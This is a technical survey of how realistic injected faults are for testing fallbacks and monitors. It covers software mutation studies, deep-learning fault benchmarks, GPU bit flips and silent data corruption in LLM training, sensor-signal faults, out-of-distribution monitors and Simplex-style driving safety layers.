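Testers already use code changes to evaluate fault handling. Lanzaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Chandra and Chen, who injected software faults into the PostgreSQL database to see whether it would stop cleanly or continue with bad data. The database's transaction mechanism, which can undo incomplete work, reduced violations of this clean-stop behavior from 7% to 2%. These percentages apply to real bugs only if the injected faults resemble them.

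Durães and Madeira (2006) tried to make code changes more realistic by starting from records of bugs in deployed software. Lanzaro and colleagues use 12 of the resulting fault types. Nine are omissions, such as a missing function call or an uninitialised variable, and the other three are wrong values, variables or expressions. Rules restrict where a tool may make each change. For example, it may remove an "if" only when the "if" encloses at most five statements, because programmers are unlikely to forget one around a larger block. The tool injects the fault types in the proportions found in the field. By contrast, one catalogue of mutation operators for C has 71 kinds of change, many of which represent slips that developers would normally catch before release.

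Even a realistic type of fault can be unrealistic in a particular place in the code. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues examined this in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), using G-SWFIT, the injection method that Durães and Madeira developed. They counted an injected fault as unrepresentative if the system's regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught it, because a real bug of that kind would probably not have survived until release. In more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative by this criterion. The share varied between files and functions, and the researchers proposed using classification algorithms to filter out unrepresentative faults automatically before a test.

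The 72% figure is at the upper end of the results and depends partly on how thorough the regression tests were. A fault that passes the filter is hard for the tests to catch but may still be unrealistic, because programmers may never make that mistake or because its effect on a fallback may be unusual. Even so, an unfiltered set of faults probably makes a fallback look better than it is, since faults that every test run exposes tend to cause early, obvious failures that a monitor would also detect easily. This conclusion about fallbacks is an inference, because the experiments measured detection by tests.

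In *Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?* (2014), Kikuchi and colleagues compared failures instead of faults. They collected 43,742 Linux crash logs from Red Hat. They then injected 50,000 faults into the Linux file system with SAFE, the tool that Lanzaro and colleagues also used, and carried out 71,470 runs. The crashes caused by injected faults did not match the real ones in their causes, the system calls that crashed or the modules where the crashes occurred.

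They call this result preliminary and offer two explanations, unrealistic faults and an unrealistic workload. The choice of target may also have contributed, since faults in the file system can't be expected to reproduce crashes that begin in other parts of Linux. The method also misses bugs that make Linux return wrong data without crashing, because they leave no crash log. Even so, a large collection of logs could give testers the real shares they need to reweight their results.

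### Why mutation studies give better results

Research on mutation testing has reached more favourable conclusions about code changes. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche used Space, a program of about 6,000 lines developed at the European Space Agency, for which earlier researchers had collected 38 real bugs. They created mutants by replacing constants or operators, negating decisions, or deleting statements. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585 and counted the mutants and real bugs each set detected. The median detection rate was 75% for the mutants and 76% for the real bugs.

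Seven smaller programs contained bugs that experienced people had invented to be as realistic as possible. Tests detected these bugs less often than the mutants, by an average of 22 percentage points, partly because the people who assembled them had discarded any that 350 or more tests detected. Andrews and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty judging how detectable an invented bug should be, which is also a risk for anyone who designs faults for a fallback test by hand. Space was the only program with real bugs, so the close match between 75% and 76% comes from a single case.

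Just and colleagues (2014) ran a broader test in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the bugs, adding a test that exposed the bug also increased the number of mutants detected. This supports the coupling hypothesis for most of the bugs, but common mutants didn't represent the other 27%.

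These studies examine whether mutants can measure the quality of a set of tests, for which a crash and a slightly wrong number both count as detected. Predicting how a fallback will respond is harder. Suppose a set of tests detects 75% of the mutants and 75% of the real bugs in a program. All the detected mutants crash the program, but only half of the detected bugs do, and the other half make it produce plausible wrong numbers. The detection rates match, but a heartbeat monitor would catch all of the detected mutants and only half of the detected bugs.

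The studies also differ in which real bugs they use for comparison. Developers and users found the bugs in Space during testing and in operation, whereas Natella and colleagues were interested only in bugs that remain after testing. A mutant that regression tests always catch may be a good substitute for a bug found in development but not for one that reaches the customer. Andrews and colleagues also discarded every mutant that none of the 13,585 tests detected, assuming that these changes had no effect. That is a reasonable approximation for their purpose, but some of the discarded mutants may have been real faults that are very hard to trigger, which are the kind a fallback has to handle.

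An earlier experiment by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse compared the internal errors that faults cause, which is closer to what a fallback test needs. Lanzaro and colleagues report that the errors from 12 real bugs and 24 mutants spread through a small safety-critical program in overlapping ways. This is encouraging for using code changes as substitute faults, but 12 bugs in one small program are too few to show how often the match will hold.

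### Faults in deep learning programs

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its training data and settings as well as its code, so a developer's mistake can be in any of these. Humbatova and colleagues built a taxonomy of 92 types of fault from 1,059 discussions on the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub and from interviews with 20 developers, then checked it in a survey of 21 others. The group's fault-injection tool, DeepCrime, offers 24 kinds of change derived from 793 real faults. It can, for example, alter the training data or replace the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. The tester then trains the network with the fault in place.

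This is the neural-network equivalent of a code change, because training turns the injected mistake into whatever wrong behaviour it naturally causes. But DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while real faults may combine several, as Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*. A tester can build a combined fault by applying the tool repeatedly, if the tool can inject every part of it.

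Comparing injected faults with real ones requires a trustworthy set of real faults. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five published benchmarks and found 305 suitable for analysis. They then checked whether the faulty code and the fix each matched the original report, whether the training data were the same, and whether those data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 (15.4%) met all four conditions.

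Some of the mismatches change the problem completely. In one original report, a network for predicting the toxicity of chemicals returned zero whenever the correct answer was negative, because its output function turns negative numbers into zero. The benchmark's version trains the network on the developer's posted list of correct answers, arranged in eight columns, instead of the original data file. In another case, the accepted fix corrected one line and raised accuracy from 10% to 95%, but the benchmark's version of the fix also changed two layers of the network and the batch size.

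The team next tried to reproduce 90 faults, running the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each, and succeeded with 49. They had reached 90 by dropping the two conditions on training data for faults in which arrays of numbers have the wrong shape, since the data make little difference to such faults. A benchmark of these shape faults supplied 142 of the 305 faults analyzed. These faults usually stop the program with an error message, so a developer would normally fix them long before a fallback had to handle them.

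The shortage of good examples affects later work. The benchmark in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), for instance, supplements nine real faults with artificial ones from DeepCrime. The real faults come from DeepFD, one of the five collections that Jahangirova and colleagues examined.

Even a faithful copy of a reported fault may be a poor substitute in a fallback test. A developer who asks for help because a network is only 10% accurate has already noticed the problem and is unlikely to deploy the network. The faults that matter most for a fallback leave average accuracy high enough for release and cause failures only on certain inputs. These are again bugs that survive testing, and a collection of developers' questions will tend to underrepresent them.

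In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) injected faults into transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They did this to help developers find bugs, not to test fallbacks. They started from published taxonomies of real faults and turned 45 root causes into 52 kinds of change, such as ignoring the mask that hides later words from the model, reusing outdated stored values and scaling some of the weights. They applied the changes to seven small models, each with at most 125 million parameters.

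A fallback test could borrow several checks from this procedure. A program first confirms that the change affected only the intended part of the model. The researchers then train a faulty copy and a clean copy with each of five random seeds, so that both copies in a pair have the same random starting conditions. They keep a fault only if the faulty copy does worse in all five pairs. If the fault had no effect, this would happen only once in 2⁵ = 32 cases, or about 3% of the time, which is below their 5% significance threshold. Of 4,096 injected faults, 2,778 passed. The pass rate was 82% for encoder models, which the researchers used to classify text, and 55% for decoder models, which generate it.

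Jahan and colleagues discard the other 1,318 faults because they can't be sure that these had any effect. That makes sense for training a diagnostic tool, which needs reliable labels. But it is almost the opposite of the filter that Natella and colleagues proposed, which removes faults that tests consistently catch. Jahan and colleagues' check would discard a fault that leaves average performance unchanged but causes a dangerous answer to one rare kind of request. A tester who evaluated a fallback with the remaining faults would favor faults that ordinary performance tests can already find.

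The researchers also tried their diagnostic tool on real bugs. They collected 20 bug reports from open-source projects and reproduced 11 of the bugs. The tool detected eight of the 11 and identified the root cause of four. On the injected faults, it identified about 80% of root causes. If the 11 bugs were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 69%, so the tool probably does identify fewer root causes for real bugs, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

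One of the successes shows how an injected fault can represent a real bug with a different cause. In an image-generation library, a developer had merged three sets of weights into one for speed. A fine-tuning method kept updating the three old sets, which the model no longer used, so training ran without errors but had no effect on the output. The closest injected fault stops updates to weights that the model still uses. Both faults leave almost no updates in the part of the model that produces the output, and the tool recognised the real bug from this pattern.

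The tool missed another real bug that appeared only during text generation, when the model reuses stored values from earlier words. The tool takes its measurements during training and doesn't track those values from one word to the next. Injecting more kinds of fault into the same training runs would not have helped, because the tool would still not have measured text generation.

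## Injected bit flips compared with real hardware faults

A correct program still gives wrong results if the chip runs it incorrectly. Testers usually imitate this by flipping one bit, which assumes that a hardware fault briefly changes one stored value. That assumption is easier to check than the corresponding one about software bugs, because researchers can put a working chip in a particle beam or run a machine with a known defect next to a healthy one.

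### One particle, many wrong values

Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which execute thousands of small tasks, called threads, at once. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and a circuit called the scheduler manages each group. When a group multiplies two matrices, each thread computes its own part of the result. A neutron that disturbs one thread's register (the small store for the number it is working on) may cause one wrong number, but a neutron that hits the scheduler can disturb an instruction for the whole group. All 32 threads then produce wrong numbers, often as a block in the result.

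The standard test flips one bit in one register, so it imitates a neutron that hits a register but not one that hits the scheduler. Software tools can't reach the scheduler, but they can reproduce the effect of a hit there by changing the output of all 32 threads.

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) compares both kinds of injection with the effects of real neutrons. The researchers exposed two generations of Nvidia GPU, the Tesla K40 and the newer V100, to neutron beams at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beams deliver hundreds of millions of times as many neutrons as reach sea level naturally, with a similar mix of energies. The experiments covered the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of normal use. Errors occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 program runs, so two particles seldom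 disturbed the same run.

The K40 ran two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and an image classifier, ResNet. The V100 ran the object detector YOLOv3. The researchers called a silent corruption "critical" if it changed which objects the network found or how it labelled them, and "tolerable" if it only changed some of the output numbers. They also ran matrix multiplications separately because they make up 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks. In most corrupted matrices, a single particle had damaged more than one element.

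For the injections, they used four fault models on the V100:

- one flipped bit in the output of one instruction
- one random value in place of that output
- random values in all 32 threads of a group
- zeros in all 32 threads of a group

In matrix multiplication, a flipped bit always produced exactly one wrong element, while the group faults produced blocks of wrong elements in 69% to 99% of cases, depending on the number format and the circuits in use. The team also injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3 for each of two number formats. With 32-bit numbers, flipped bits changed the output in 2.9% of cases and groups of zeros in 4.0%. The critical-error rate was much higher for random values, at 39.0% for a single random value and 50.1% for a group.

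The four fault models combined came very close to the beam's rate of critical errors. Their combined rate was 8.66 times the rate for single-bit flips alone with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times with 16-bit numbers. A tester who only flips single bits would therefore badly underestimate how often a particle strike makes the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there. The effect on a monitor's measured success is harder to predict, because a block of random numbers does more damage than one wrong number but may also be easier to detect.

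This is good evidence against the single-bit model and weaker evidence for the mixture. The mixture contained equal numbers of each fault type, but nobody has measured how often real particles produce each one, so testers can't reweight the results to match real frequencies. Random groups alone gave almost twice the combined rate and single-bit flips gave far less, so some mixture of the four types was bound to match the beam results. The equal mixture may have matched them partly by luck.

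To keep the number of runs manageable, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults only into frames that had already produced critical errors under the beam. Faults may change the detections more easily on these frames than on average ones, which would raise the injected rates. This should affect the ratio of 8.66 less, because the selection applied to every fault model.

### What error-correcting memory prevents

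Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the K40, switching it on reduced silent corruption by 21% for YOLOv1, 13.6% for Faster R-CNN and 22% for ResNet. But the critical share of the remaining corruptions rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. Taken literally, these figures mean that critical errors became four to six times as frequent with ECC on, which is hard to explain physically. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues conclude only that ECC prevented many tolerable errors but didn't reduce the critical ones.

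The likely reason is that ECC protects stored values, and storage faults mostly produce one wrong element or a line of them. The more damaging blocks of wrong elements come from faults in scheduling and execution, which ECC doesn't cover.

ECC also increased crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because the GPU stops the program when it detects two flipped bits that it can't repair. This is a good trade for a fallback because a heartbeat monitor can detect a halt. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption in every configuration the team tested, so killing the process is a fair substitute for many particle strikes. But killing the process doesn't test how the fallback handles blocks of wrong numbers that get past both ECC and the heartbeat monitor.

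### Defects that stay in the chip

A neutron that hits a chip usually leaves it undamaged, and the next computation is correct. A neutron beam doesn't reproduce the lasting faults caused by manufacturing defects and wear. A permanent defect can corrupt every computation that uses the damaged part, while an intermittent one acts only under certain conditions, such as heavy load or high temperature.

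These defects matter most in training large language models, which occupies thousands of processors for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's paper *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new failure modes that the company's engineers had to resolve on AMD's newer GPUs.

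Defective chips are hard to obtain, so Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They used the circuit design of a data-centre GPU, reduced to two of its processing blocks, and simulated each defect by holding one point in the circuit at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small programs on the simulated chip, with one defect at a time. More than three million simulator hours produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values.

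Single-bit flips were a minority here too. About half of the wrong values (50.7%) were zeros, 48.3% were other valid numbers, and only 1.0% were infinities or "not a number" (NaN), which software can easily detect. Among the valid but wrong numbers, fewer than 40% had exactly one flipped bit, compared with 72% to 98% in an earlier study of ordinary processors. Defects in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing block's output, and the wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory.

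The share of zeros may depend on the test programs. Many control defects stopped a computation from writing its result, so the output memory kept the zeros it started with. In a real training run, that memory might hold numbers from an earlier step. The same defect would then leave an old but plausible value, which would be harder for a monitor to detect.

### Fifteen machines with real silent corruption

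Ma and colleagues studied real defects in 15 machines, each with several AI accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. The provider gave them temporary access to these machines. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. Healthy machines produce identical results under these conditions, so any difference came from the faulty machine.

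One wrong value can affect everything computed after it, so the researchers used three set-ups. To examine single computations, they compared the healthy and faulty machines' outputs from each attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of a transformer layer, and replaced the faulty machine's output with the healthy one before the next block began. To examine single training steps, they compared the gradients, which determine how a step changes the model's weights, and copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after each step. For whole runs, they let the errors accumulate.

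The table shows seven of the 15 machines. Its last column covers fine-tuning, in which Ma and colleagues further trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions.

| Machine | Wrong values per billion in attention outputs | Worst gradient error in one step | Fine-tuned models (of 6) whose answers differed from the healthy machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900,000 | 5.1% | 6 |
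| 10 | 4,780,000 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 1 | 15,500 | 3.7% | 6 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 6, two of them useless |
| 14 | 0.065 | 3.7% | 4 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |

No single bit-flip rate could represent all these machines, because the error rates of machines 11 and 14 differ by a factor of more than 400 million. The size of the errors also varied widely. In the worst case on machine 10, the wrong values were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value, while the average error on machine 15 never exceeded 2%.

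A machine's error rate also poorly predicted how much harm it did. Machine 10 produced millions of times as many wrong values as machine 6, yet its fine-tuned models worked normally. On machine 6, the training loss jumped suddenly near the end of one run, and the resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly. A second model from the same machine also scored zero. The other 88 fine-tuned models were usable, and their answers usually differed from those of models fine-tuned on the healthy machine by no more than reordering the training data would have caused.

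The errors also came in bursts. Machines 7 and 14 computed correctly most of the time, with occasional spikes of wrong values. Machines 10 and 11 were worst in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts a heavy load on the whole system. In one run, machine 13 worked correctly for 450 steps before its first error.

Measuring the errors made them less frequent. Comparing every block slows the accelerators down, and these defects seem to depend on load. With these frequent comparisons, machine 14 made errors only rarely in about 4,000 steps, but it made errors in every step when the researchers compared gradients just once per step. Three machines, including machine 2, produced no wrong values under the frequent comparisons, though all 15 did in the gradient experiment. The table's first column therefore probably understates the error rates in normal training, as would a health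 check that leaves the machine lightly loaded.

Ma and colleagues also tested a detection method that adds a checksum to matrix multiplication. If C = AB, the row sums of C should equal A times the vector of row sums of B. The computer calculates both and flags an error if they differ by more than rounding can explain. The method flagged errors frequently on machine 14 but rarely or never on the others.

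They suggest three explanations. The errors may have been too small or too rare to exceed the rounding limit, the extra work may have lowered the load and with it the error rate, or the defects may lie outside the circuits that multiply matrices. The test used 32-bit numbers because the rounding limit doesn't hold for the 16-bit format common in training, where the method raised false alarms on healthy machines. The detector would probably have done much better in a test that injected large errors into matrix multiplications.

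The provider's tests had caught all 15 machines, so they are not a random sample of defective hardware. Those tests include a short training run with known correct results. The sample leaves out defects that such tests miss, which are the ones most likely to remain in service. The average over the 15 therefore can't be used to estimate how often silent corruption occurs in a data centre. Even machines selected in this way differed greatly, which is evidence against the usual single-bit model. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training, so testing a machine once before a run isn't enough.

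### What the 2026 injection studies assume

Three fault-injection studies from 2026 examine language model training in more detail than is possible with 15 borrowed machines, because the researchers choose where and when each fault occurs.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real hardware. The team simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 of the resulting error patterns, and replayed such patterns in 7,664 training runs. Models tolerated infrequent faults, but in some circuits and number formats even a moderate fault rate made training diverge. Each run had one defect in a fixed place, which fits a damaged chip. To imitate intermittent defects, the team randomly decided in each training step whether the defect acted, with the same probability throughout. This doesn't match real machines that have long quiet periods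 and sudden bursts of errors.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions on one GPU. A fault in every training step raised the final loss of a small model from 4.30 to 7.38, a fault in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77, and a fault in one step out of a thousand had no measurable effect. Lengthening a burst of faults from one step to nine raised the loss only from 4.30 to 4.35.

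They found that only flips in the exponent bits, which set a number's order of magnitude, measurably affected the loss, so they concentrated on those bits when evaluating their safeguard. In Tung and colleagues' simulated defects, exponent bits were the least likely to flip. The experiment is a useful stress test, but its faults have larger effects than typical hardware faults.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped four random bits in each of many randomly chosen values and assumed that every fault disappears after one computation. The most visible faults were often not the most harmful. Corrupting the numbers that determine how much the model attends to each earlier word barely changed the loss at first but left the largest error at the end of training. Faults elsewhere in the forward calculation caused larger jumps in the loss, which later training steps mostly corrected.

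A monitor's measured detection rate also depended on how many values each fault corrupted. One part of Xia and colleagues' safeguard detected 35% of faults that corrupted ten values in a Llama model and 85% of those that corrupted 100,000. For a Qwen model, the rates were 15% and 67%. Someone could report the result for either fault size as the monitor's detection rate, and without data on how many values real faults corrupt, nobody could say which was closer to the rate in real use.

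The errors on real machines don't fit a model of random, independent, single events. A defective machine keeps producing errors, whereas the model would spread them evenly over all machines. Its errors also cluster in time, apparently because they depend on load. They aren't single either, since machine 11 got almost 3% of its attention outputs wrong. Ma and colleagues measured the number and size of the wrong values but not their bit patterns, so their data can't confirm the regular spacing or the zeros in the simulations.

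### Alarms, recomputation and rollback

The fallbacks in training are to repeat a step, return to an earlier saved copy of the model, or remove a machine. Each needs a trigger, and the simplest is a jump in the loss.

That trigger misses many faults. Machine 10 corrupted computations throughout, yet its loss matched the healthy machine's. In Xia and colleagues' experiments on the Llama model, faults that each corrupted ten values left the final loss 0.017 too high, both with no protection and with a loss-spike alarm. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down. Training with the alarm continued, but the final loss was still 0.115 too high. An alarm for infinities and NaN values did about as badly. This is consistent with Tung and colleagues' simulations, in which 1% of wrong values were infinities or NaNs. However, one defect can corrupt many values, so the share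 of defects that trigger the alarm may be higher.

Altenbernd and colleagues use a better trigger, an unusual change in the size of the model's weight updates, and repeat the step when it occurs. In their tests, faults raised the smallest model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61. Repeating steps brought it back to 3.50 and slowed training by about 1%. But they switched the fault off during the repeat, as did Xia and colleagues, so their results show that repeating a step works if the hardware computes correctly the second time. Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the fault could return.

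When errors come in bursts, repeating a corrupted step is more likely to produce another wrong result. A hypothetical machine might corrupt one step in 100 on average, but eight in ten during a burst. A step repeated during a burst would then go wrong 80% of the time, compared with 1% if errors were independent. If the two wrong results differ, comparing them may still reveal the error, but it doesn't supply a correct result. A permanent defect could produce the same wrong result twice, so that comparing them reveals nothing.

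Repeating the work on a different machine avoids this. Ma and colleagues propose adding a spare worker that, at each step, repeats one other worker's calculation and compares the gradients. However, it checks each machine only rarely. With 1,000 workers and one chosen at random at each step, a ten-step burst of errors on one machine has about a 1% chance of being detected. A machine that makes errors in every step would go undetected for about 1,000 steps on average.

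Rollback needs a copy saved before the damage began, and a late alarm gives little indication of when it began. Suppose machine 13, with its first error after step 450, had triggered an alarm at step 2,000. Rolling back 100 steps would have restored weights with more than 1,400 steps of accumulated drift. Such drift did no visible harm in most of Ma and colleagues' runs, so restoring those weights may often be acceptable, but engineers couldn't assume that the restored model was undamaged.

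Rollback also achieves little if the defective machine stays in the job. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) says the usual practice in production is to detect the faulty machine, remove it and then roll back. If engineers remove the wrong machine, the restart itself may be risky, because the error rates of machines 10 and 11 peaked in the first few steps of a run. An injection test that restarts on healthy hardware can't reveal this problem. To test for it, the tester has to keep the fault active during recovery and make it more frequent under heavy load.

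## Degraded inputs and forced errors in perception and robot control

A driving system can miss a lorry even if its code has no bugs and its chips compute correctly. Testers can imitate such a miss by degrading the sensor signal, showing the system something unlike its training data, or overwriting its output with a wrong answer.

### Degrading a sensor signal

Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, give formulas for eight faults in a car's sensor signals. Five of them multiply the healthy signal h(t) or add something to it, so a tester can combine them in one expression:

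f(t) = g · h(t) + b + n(t) + d(t) + s(t)

Here f(t) is the faulty signal, g the gain, b a constant offset, n(t) random noise, d(t) a slow drift and s(t) a short spike. For a healthy sensor, g is 1 and b, n(t), d(t) and s(t) are all zero. The remaining three faults need their own formulas. A stuck sensor repeats one value, a delayed sensor reports h(t − τ), the value from τ seconds ago, and packet loss removes some readings.

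Suppose a car is 60 metres behind a slower lorry, closes the gap at a steady 5 metres per second, and should start braking when the gap reaches 30 metres.

| Fault in the distance sensor | Reading after t seconds (m) | True gap when braking starts | Closing speed implied by the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 5t | 30 m | 5 m/s |
| Gain of 1.2 | 72 − 6t | 25 m | 6 m/s |
| Offset of +5 m | 65 − 5t | 25 m | 5 m/s |
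| Delay of 1 s | 65 − 5t | 25 m | 5 m/s |
| Stuck at 60 m | 60 | The car never brakes | 0 m/s |

The gain and the offset both delay braking by one second, but a monitor that compares the readings with a separate measurement of closing speed would detect only the gain, because the readings would imply a closing speed of 6 instead of the measured 5. A simple range check would miss every fault in the table.

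At the steady speed in this example, the offset and the delay produce identical readings. If the lorry brakes hard, the gap shrinks faster and the delay causes a larger error, while the offset stays at 5 metres. A tester who tries both faults only at a steady speed would miss that larger error.

The formulas don't specify which gain or offset a failing sensor would have. Abboush and colleagues automate a different step, choosing where to inject the fault. A language model takes a written safety requirement, such as one about uncertain speed data, and identifies which sensors should receive the fault. The best model scored 97.5% on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen sensors. This shows that the model can interpret the requirement, but not that the injected signal resembles a real sensor failure. Abboush and colleagues also limit each test to two simultaneous faults, citing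 the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, so their tests leave out a power fault that disturbs every sensor at once.

### Artificial and natural changes to images

A camera image contains millions of values, and real changes to it, such as glare or an unusual type of lorry, are seldom a simple gain or offset. Researchers still often test image classifiers on photographs edited to add noise, rotate the image or reduce contrast, hoping that a classifier that handles these edits will also handle natural changes.

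Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether robustness to artificial image changes, such as added noise, carries over to unedited photographs that differ from the training data. They found that it was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to these natural changes. Only training on more diverse data helped with several kinds of natural change. The classifier that does best on noisy images may therefore not be the best choice for driving.

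The choice of artificial image changes seems to affect how well they predict robustness to natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for selecting them, and the selected sets predicted natural robustness better than existing benchmarks did. This weakens the case for rejecting edited images altogether. But researchers still need real photographs to check whether a selection works, and a selection that works for one natural change may fail for another.

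Both papers examined image classifiers from several years ago, so the relationship may be stronger or weaker for current models. They also measured how well the classifiers performed, not how well a monitor detected their mistakes. Suppose a classifier makes as many mistakes on noisy photographs as on clean photographs of unusual lorries. A monitor that checks pixel statistics might flag most of the noisy images and none of the clean ones. Noisy images would then be a fair substitute for testing the classifier, but they would make its fallback look more reliable than it is on unusual lorries.

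### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). These monitors are easy to test because the tester can mix in images from another dataset and count how many the monitor flags, without knowing their correct labels. The test uses unfamiliar images as a substitute for wrong outputs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged on whether it catches the model's errors rather than on whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, because its purpose is to discard wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion, under which a good monitor rejects inputs the classifier gets wrong and accepts those it gets right.

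The two criteria can disagree, since a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on one much like its training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to aircraft that land by camera, therefore calls the detection of unfamiliar inputs at best "a rough proxy for actual model errors".

An invented example shows how far apart the scores can be. A test set contains 800 familiar and 200 unfamiliar images. The model is wrong on 60 familiar and 40 unfamiliar images.

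| What the monitor flags | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 190 of 200 (95%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Familiar images | 16 of 800 (2%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Correct outputs | 166 of 900 (18%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

Monitor A is excellent at recognising unfamiliar images, but it misses 60 of the 100 errors and would trigger the fallback unnecessarily 166 times. Monitor B does poorly on the usual test but is much better at detecting errors. Guérin and colleagues found both problems in experiments on popular datasets. Very good results on unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those results didn't identify the one that detected errors best.

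They also found that removing misclassified examples from the training data produced better monitors, probably because a monitor that treats all training images as safe also learns to accept those the model gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* notes that training sets often contain such images, since classifiers are rarely perfect.

Testing with unfamiliar inputs is still useful for finding weaknesses in a monitor, even though the share of inputs it flags doesn't estimate its coverage. The alternative, counting errors, requires correct labels, which are expensive and may not exist for the strangest scenes. The known errors can also be unrepresentative. An error count treats all errors alike, although mistaking a van for a lorry may not affect braking, while missing the van could cause a crash.

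A third kind of monitor examines what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features the network's answer depends on are present, and discarding the answer if they aren't. This could catch cases where the image looks normal and the network gives a confident answer but has detected nothing relevant in the image.

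The paper calls inputs with missing features "out-of-model-scope", the term that Guérin and colleagues use for inputs on which the model is wrong. But a network might detect the runway markings and still calculate the wrong position, so missing features are another proxy for a wrong output. A test of this monitor should count how many wrong positions it rejects, not only how often it detects missing features.

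### Replaying an empty road

The most direct way to imitate a wrong output is to force one, as *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) does with driving commands. It records a driving model's commands on an empty road in the CARLA driving simulator, then places an obstacle on or near the route and replays the recording, so the car drives as if the model had missed the obstacle.

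The fallback under test is a separate safety layer that finds obstacles by geometry, using a laser scanner (lidar), and brakes if the driving model has missed one. Its detection method comes with a guarantee. It will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a half-metre-high obstacle only within 30 metres. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

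An earlier version of this design, Perception Simplex, makes the car stop for nearby obstacles even if they are in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the driving model's lane detection, so the layer brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues ran each design ten times per scenario. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected model crashed every time and both safety layers prevented every crash. With an obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car completed the route in only one of ten runs with the earlier safety layer, compared with seven with the new one. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%, even if the runs are independent. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the geometric guarantee, and the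 runs mainly show that the software behaves as designed.

Replaying commands isolates the safety layer well, since every design faces the same mistake. But the recorded commands can't respond to anything. A real driving model might detect the obstacle late and swerve just as the safety layer brakes, which could be more dangerous than missing the obstacle completely. The replay also doesn't show how often such misses occur, or what the driving model's other outputs would look like during one.

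### When one fault reaches both layers

The lidar keeps working during the replay. Both the driving model and the safety layer use lidar data, so a blocked or misaligned scanner could both cause the miss and disable the check. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that no sensor fails, that lane detection is correct and that obstacles stand still. These assumptions make the guarantee provable, but they exclude this common-cause failure from the test.

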